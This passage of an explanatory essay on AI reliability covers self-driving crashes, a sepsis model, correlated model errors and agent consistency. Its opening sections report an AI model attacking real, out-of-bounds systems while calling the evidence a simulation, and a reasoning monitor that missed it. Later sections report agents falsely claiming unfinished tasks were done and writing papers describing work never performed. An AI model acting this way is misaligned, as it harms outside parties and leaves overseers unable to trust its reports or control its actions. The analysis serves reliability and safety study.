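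The researchers took the responses that Claude Mythos 5 had received from the systems it reached and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79 per cent of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its actions. It had usually described the responses as part of the simulation, even when they were hard to explain that way.

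Mythos 5 could therefore recognise a real system, but did not do so when it had already committed to a plan. The researchers also added stronger signs that the target was real at points in the record and restarted the model from there. At one point, the share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. When a message stated outright that the target was a live system on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, though in 22 per cent of these runs it looked for a simulated way to continue.

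The AI's own recent activity seems to have kept it going. A reminder about which systems were in bounds stopped it 90 per cent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time if three more of its own turns followed the reminder.

Other models made different mistakes. An unreleased research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a full replica. It stopped when it later realised that the internet was real, but in most reruns it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name.

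The test's designers share the blame. They gave the models false information about the internet connection and did not tell them which systems were out of bounds. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its released products. Believing the instructions was reasonable at the start, but became much less so as the evidence against them grew.

The assessment has limits. Anthropic was investigating its own models, and it relied heavily on other language models to classify the output. Its tools for reading a model's internal activity gave only weak signs that Mythos 5 was less sure than it claimed. METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

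### Missing understanding or faulty design?

The Tempe software comes closest to having no grasp of its situation. It did not represent the most basic fact about the woman, that she was a single object moving steadily across the road. But this was largely because Uber's programmers had designed it to discard an object's history. Thin training data may also have contributed to the changing labels, since people pushing bicycles are fairly rare, but keeping the history would have made those changes much less dangerous.

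Epic's first model represented sepsis only through what doctors did about it, and little in its training data would have led it to form any other representation. The second version scored better, which suggests that hospital records contained more useful information than the first version had learned to use. Epic changed the definition of sepsis, the type of model and the local training at once, so the studies don't show which change helped most.

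Neither system understood what was happening, but a developer needs a more specific diagnosis to know what to repair. Uber had to change a rule, and Epic had to change what it trained its model to predict.

Mythos 5 is harder to repair in this way because it already had the knowledge it needed. It failed more like the models that recommended an impossible plan but could supply the missing fact when asked separately. Anthropic could not trace the failure to a single cause in its training, but found that newer models showed less of this biased reasoning and that more alignment training reduced it.

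The news study provides the least evidence about causes, because the journalists judged finished answers. An invented detail may come from a model's tendency to guess, and an outdated one from a poor search, but the two errors can look much the same to a reader.

The people who were supposed to catch some of these mistakes made their own. The operator in Tempe was looking away, and the remote worker in Michigan gave the wrong answer. Backup software can fail too. Anthropic later tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, but the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated.

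### Why incident reports don't give a failure rate

Suppose that a system meets a certain situation $N$ times, fails with probability $p$ each time, and that someone reports each failure with probability $d$. The expected number of reports is

$$N\times p\times d.$$

We can't calculate the failure rate, $p$, from the reports alone, because we don't know how many stopped buses Waymo's cars encountered. If Austin's 20 videos came from 200 encounters, the cars failed 10 per cent of the time, but if they came from 20,000, the rate was 0.1 per cent. In either case, the true rate would be higher if the cameras missed some failures.

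Miles driven are a poor measure of how often Waymo's cars encounter stopped school buses. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, the cars had driven more than 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. The agency reasonably inferred that there had probably been earlier incidents. But most of those miles presumably involved no stopped school bus, so dividing incidents by mileage would make the fault look much rarer than it is for a child getting off a bus.

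Austin's buses also had cameras that recorded passing vehicles. A city without such cameras might report far fewer incidents even if the cars behaved the same way.

The same problem affects the finding that most incidents came after Waymo's update. If, for illustration, there were 20 reports in the three months before the update and 30 in the twelve months after it, 60 per cent of the incidents came afterwards, but the monthly number fell from nearly seven to two and a half. The improvement per vehicle would be larger if the fleet had grown, but the real improvement would be smaller if incidents had been reported more carefully before the update. NHTSA still has good reason to investigate, because a complete repair should have left very few incidents.

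The failure rate in Anthropic's figures depends heavily on which situations are counted. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, or about one in 69 million. But nearly all those transcripts came from situations in which this failure could not have happened. In a simulated version of the relevant situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. These rates may not carry over to real systems, because a model that said it was in a simulation was correct.

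The sepsis and news researchers could calculate failure rates because they collected successes as well as failures. Those rates apply to the hospitals and questions they studied and may differ elsewhere. A single crash gives no failure rate, but the second-by-second record from Tempe explains the software's failure better than a rate could.

Deciding whether to replace people also requires the same figures for people. Five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin that January morning, so human drivers break this law too. Testing Waymo's claim that its cars do better would require counting all the stopped buses that human drivers and Waymo's cars met, including those where the driver or car waited and nobody made a report.

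## What does this imply for reliability?

People deciding whether to rely on an AI system usually start with its average test score, which is a poor guide when failures are concentrated in certain kinds of cases. Bhatia's puzzle network failed on nearly solved boards, and KataGo failed on large rings. Two people who use the same system for different cases can therefore get very different results.

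### The cases behind an average

OpenAI reported in November 2026 that AI agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks lasting two to four hours (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the checks on training runs, but at only 25 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a model after training). A team that used them only for such coding tasks would see little more than half the average success rate.

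Suppose that a system is right in a share $a_f$ of familiar cases and a share $a_u$ of unfamiliar ones, and that a share $u$ of all cases are unfamiliar. Its average accuracy is

$$(1-u)\,a_f+u\,a_u.$$

If a system's accuracy is 99.9 per cent on familiar cases ($a_f$) and 20 per cent on unfamiliar ones ($a_u$), it scores 99.1 per cent on a test in which 1 per cent of the cases are unfamiliar. If 10 per cent of a customer's cases are unfamiliar, accuracy falls to 91.9 per cent, although the system has not changed.

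A perfect test result has the same weakness. If a system fails each test with probability $p$, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests is $(1-p)^{300}$. This equals 5 per cent when $p$ is 0.00994 and is lower for any higher $p$, so 300 passes give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 1 per cent on the failure rate.

The bound holds only for cases like those tested. If the system always fails on a kind of case that makes up one in 1,000, a random sample of 300 will contain no such case about 74 per cent of the time, since $0.999^{300}\approx0.74$. The bound is still correct, because the overall failure rate is below 1 per cent, but it doesn't help someone who has the rare case. The tests must also be independent. If they are 30 questions, each worded ten ways, and the wording makes no difference to the result, the upper bound is about 9.5 per cent.

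### Failures that repeat

Two systems can both have an average accuracy of 80 per cent and fail in different ways. Suppose one succeeds four times out of five on every task, while the other always succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and always fails on the rest. If a user runs each task five times and takes the majority answer, the first system's accuracy rises to about 94 per cent because its failures are random. The second stays at 80 per cent because its failures are systematic. But the second may be the better choice for someone who can identify the tasks it fails in advance, since the first gets all five runs of a task right only 33 per cent of the time.

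Real failures are often partly consistent and partly variable. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* (de la Gueronniere, 2026) describes tests by the data company Toloka in which agents did office tasks, such as handling complaints, in simulated business software. In one task, a guest complained that a rental advertised with three bedrooms had only two. GPT-5.5 issued the same $313 refund in all five runs, but recorded it correctly as a full refund in three and wrongly as a partial refund in two. In about three-quarters of the cases where a GPT or Claude model failed a task more than once but also sometimes passed it, all the failed runs contained the same mistake.

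Identical mistakes make a majority vote fail only when they outnumber the right answers, as with a misconception that most people share. A majority vote would have corrected the refund error, so De la Gueronniere goes too far in concluding that retries and majority votes don't fix such errors.

### A hundred steps in a row

Agents that work for hours take many steps, and small error rates add up. If a task has 100 steps, each step is 99 per cent reliable, the failures are independent and any failure ruins the task, the chance of success is

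$$0.99^{100}\approx0.37.$$

To succeed 90 per cent of the time, the agent would need about 99.9 per cent reliability at each step.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. An agent that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes would also finish about 90 per cent of the tasks. If the failures were instead confined to 1 per cent of the tasks, with every step in those going wrong, the agent would finish 99 per cent. The average reliability per step is the same in each case, so a developer has to test whole tasks to find out how often the agent finishes them.

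### When one model checks another

A second checker seems an obvious safeguard. If two checkers each miss 5 per cent of errors, they jointly miss only 0.25 per cent if their misses are independent ($0.05\times0.05$), but 5 per cent if they miss exactly the same ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for the cases in between. If the checkers miss errors with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share that both miss is

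$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

A correlation of just 0.3 raises the joint miss rate from 0.25 to about 1.7 per cent, nearly seven times the independent figure.

Language models' errors are substantially correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random. More accurate models gave the same wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

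Part of this overlap in errors may come from faulty answer keys. If the official answer is wrong, two models that give the right one will appear to share an error. As models improve, such cases should make up a larger share of their remaining "errors", which would make the strongest models look more alike than they are. Both leaderboards used questions from MMLU, a test with known mistakes.

Later studies found the same problem in other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Weaker models also lower the accuracy of such a vote, so shared errors don't fully explain why it did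 worse than the best model.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, but people often disagreed with each other too. By the same measure, human judges were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, so ambiguity explains some of the models' agreement but probably not all of it.

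Knowing how often pairs of models fail together doesn't reveal how often a whole group does. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on the same mathematics problems. A router or vote that picks one of the models' answers must be wrong when every model is wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of problems that all of them miss. The correlations between pairs predicted a $\beta$ of 2.3 per cent, but the true figure was 5.2 per cent. This result rests on just 17 problems, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

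Errors in forecasts are even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The comparison with humans is also rough, because the human figures come from different questions.

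Choosing models from different companies helps less than it seems. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether it treated a claim as true. The probes' errors had a correlation of 0.26 for models from different families and 0.36 for models from the same family. But both models in a pair still accepted 8.9 per cent of the false claims when they came from different families, compared with 9.8 per cent when they came from the same one. With another type of probe, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. As the formula shows, a checker's own error rate can matter as much as its independence.

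A different model can still find errors that another review by the same model would miss. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. Two reviews by the model that had written the pieces found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not find significantly fewer errors than this mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model.

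### Consistency and knowing when to stop

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) tries to measure reliability separately from average accuracy. The team tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the others contained errors.

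They ran every task five times, reworded the instructions, made some of the agents' tools fail and changed the format of the data. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Across models released over two years, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

Their measure of consistency is strict. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs on a task, its score for that task is $(2\hat p-1)^2$. It scores 1 if it always succeeds, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that usually succeeds can therefore have a low consistency score. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a high score doesn't show that an agent is good.

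Most agents coped well with tool failures and changes in data format, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task and so vary more from run to run.

The results on confidence are the most useful for deciding when to trust an agent. Newer models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to how often they were right. But calibration alone can't identify the failures. An agent that is right on 80 per cent of its tasks and claims 80 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, yet the user can't tell from its confidence which answers to check. The team therefore also measured how well confidence separated successes from failures. This separation had generally improved on τ-bench, but not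 noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

Rabanser and colleagues answer the objection that reliability will take care of itself as models get better. They agree that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from always right, and that two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how predictable their failures are. Their argument is convincing for the models they tested, but it is less clear how far it applies to newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra. They also used only two sets of tasks, each with one harness, which is too little to settle the matter for agents in general.

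### Do hard failures survive upgrades?

Toloka's results suggest that waiting for the next release is unlikely to fix the tasks a model consistently fails. De la Gueronniere separated tasks that a model sometimes passed from those it failed in all five runs. The next version reliably solved 16 to 49 per cent of the first group, but only 1 to 7 per cent of the second. Upgrades also broke some tasks that the older version had reliably solved, amounting to between 0.6 and 2 per cent of all tasks. Toloka's later report, *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move*, found the same pattern when it compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Fable 5, which reliably solved 45 per cent of the first group and 7 per cent of the second.

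Toloka sells training data and testing, so it has an interest in finding faults that a better model won't fix. Its definition of a fix also makes hard failures look more permanent than they are. It counted a task as fixed only if the new model passed all five runs, so a task that went from no successes to four still counted as a failure. We would also expect some slower progress on the harder group from any gradual improvement. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 only twelve days apart. If each upgrade fixed 7 per cent of the remaining hard failures, ten upgrades would fix about half.

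Independent studies give a more mixed picture. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a tool that finds a model's weaknesses and groups them by type. The tool found 16 types of failure in GPT-3.5 but only 5 in GPT-5.2, and the average error rate fell from 75 to 29 per cent, though some weaknesses persisted. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents doing security tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash often got stuck partway because it couldn't work out a communication protocol. Getting past that point no longer reliably led to success for Gemini 3.7, so a repair designed for the older model might not have helped the newer one.

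Newer models are not always more predictable. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) tested how well models judge the quality of software requirements. Median accuracy rose from 65 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 74 per cent for Opus 4.7, but across the models tested, newer generations were not consistently more stable from run to run.

Toloka's finding is therefore plausible for a single upgrade on office tasks, but it doesn't hold generally over longer periods. The clearest counterexample is ARC-AGI-3, on which leading models scored almost zero in March 2026 and nearly 100 per cent in September, though some of the gain came from the harness. A company with a task that always fails should test each new release on it, without counting on the next one to succeed.

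### Which remedy fits which cause?

Broader training data can fix failures caused by gaps in the data. In Toloka's *Teaching a 4B agent enterprise tool use*, less than a day of training on the company's own data raised a small model's success rate on customer-support tasks from 6 to 71 per cent. This shows only that the model improved on the kind of work Toloka trained it for. Simulation can supply rare cases if the developer knows the rules well enough to simulate them correctly. Neither broader data nor simulation helps much with cases that nobody thought to include.

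Such cases call for a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs or answers that are likely to be wrong. But a detector also learns from examples, so it can fail in the same way as the system it monitors. Gorbett and colleagues trained one to find claims that two models had wrongly accepted. Its AUC (the measure used for the sepsis models, where guessing would give 0.5) was 0.82 on familiar datasets but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

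A logical consistency check can find errors without labelled examples. Suppose a model accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". At least one answer must be wrong, and a program can detect this without knowing which one. Gorbett and colleagues used this to prove that pairs of models shared errors. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check finds no error.

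Letting a system abstain can reduce guessing, even the guessing that tests encourage, if the system can tell its good answers from its bad ones. A group of models can also abstain when no answer wins enough votes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected groups whose members were likely to fail in different ways and compared them with equally capable groups. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, the diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also 1.2 fewer right ones, and left 5.5 more questions unanswered. A hospital might accept that exchange if a doctor can take over the unanswered cases, which would otherwise remain unresolved.

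When a system has no coherent model of its task, a developer can have it write one as a program, as the best ARC-AGI-3 agents sometimes did. A wrong rule is much easier to find in code than in a network's weights. But this is hard when nobody can write down everything that matters about a situation. Access to written rules isn't enough either. In Toloka's tests, agents that looked up the relevant policy succeeded only 10.6 percentage points more often than those that didn't, and more than half of the remaining errors concerned policy and business rules. Toloka recommends separate programs that check whether the final records comply with the policy, but it doesn't report how many errors they would prevent.

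A formal proof can cover every possible input, while testing covers only a sample. A proof that a program never divides by zero holds even for rare inputs, provided that its assumptions about the computer are correct. But a proof guarantees only the statement that someone chose to prove. A sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in order, so a useful requirement must also rule out losing items. Even if Uber had proved that its software waited one second before emergency braking, as its programmers intended, the car would still have hit the woman in Tempe. For many tasks, such as writing a helpful medical explanation, nobody knows how to state the requirement precisely enough to prove that a system meets it.

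Human review can catch failures that none of these methods anticipated, particularly when checking an answer is easier than producing it. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10 per cent of its tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. But the reviewer has to stay alert, which the operator in Tempe failed to do, and people tend to trust a system too much after seeing it succeed many times.

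Over-trust can cancel out part of an improvement in accuracy. In an invented example, a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions, and a careful reviewer catches 80, leaving 20. A better system makes only 10 errors in 1,000, but the reviewer sees so few that they pay less attention and catch just 2. Eight errors remain, which is fewer than 20 but four times as many as if the reviewer still caught 80 per cent. A company can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by slipping known errors into the work.

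A reviewer also can't rely on the agent's own account of what it did. In Toloka's tests, when models other than GPT failed a task, they told the user it was done 28 to 45 per cent of the time. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine agents wrote 135 scientific papers that followed up existing research. Of these, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. A reviewer who read only the paper could easily miss that, so reviewers need the records as well.

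### Checkable work and open-ended work

Most of these remedies work best when someone can say exactly what counts as a correct result. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. This would make sense, since companies can train models on automatic checks far more easily than on experts' judgments of research ideas.

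Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) draws its main evidence from "shadow evaluations". The team gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain type of neural network. The papers' original authors then judged what the agents had written. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), republished from Nature Portfolio, reports that the agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and that their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6.

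*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that two agents did all the engineering without help but struggled to decide what to do next. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day, often because of results from poor or artificial data, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Many of the problems that the experts later found had already come up in the agents' own automated reviews, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying something new. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

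Two papers are a very small sample. The judges knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The team acknowledges that its members are known for their views in this debate, and it brought in collaborators who did not all share those views. Some experts told Nature that a tighter harness would solve part of the problem, but a second model in a different harness failed in similar ways.

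Other tests also found a large gap. None of the 135 papers in Welleck's study met all the conditions set by scientists in the field. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to discover a training method as good as one that researchers had recently published but the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain. A program can immediately measure that gain, so the difficulty can't lie only in judging the work. Finding a good idea may also be hard for an agent.

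The opposing view is that these weaknesses belong to particular models and will disappear as capabilities improve. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. They also cite analyses finding that AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts. On the physics projects in FrontierPhysics, newer OpenAI models met the essential requirements more often, although an automatic check could not judge all of them.

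This is good evidence that open-ended work is improving, but it doesn't contradict Kapoor and colleagues, since the gap can grow while both kinds of work improve. Two shadow evaluations from one summer don't show that the gap is growing, either. Showing that would take repeated measurements of both kinds of work on comparable scales.

Better performance on the checkable part of a job also has a limited effect if the rest doesn't improve. Suppose an agent chooses a worthwhile question 30 per cent of the time and then carries out the study correctly 80 per cent of the time. It produces a good study in 24 per cent of its attempts. Perfect execution would raise this only to 30 per cent, whereas choosing well 60 per cent of the time would raise it to 48 per cent.

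Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models and better harnesses. They will need new unpublished papers each time, because a later model could find the answers to the first two online or have been trained on them. The new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so it could take many papers to tell whether the agents have improved.
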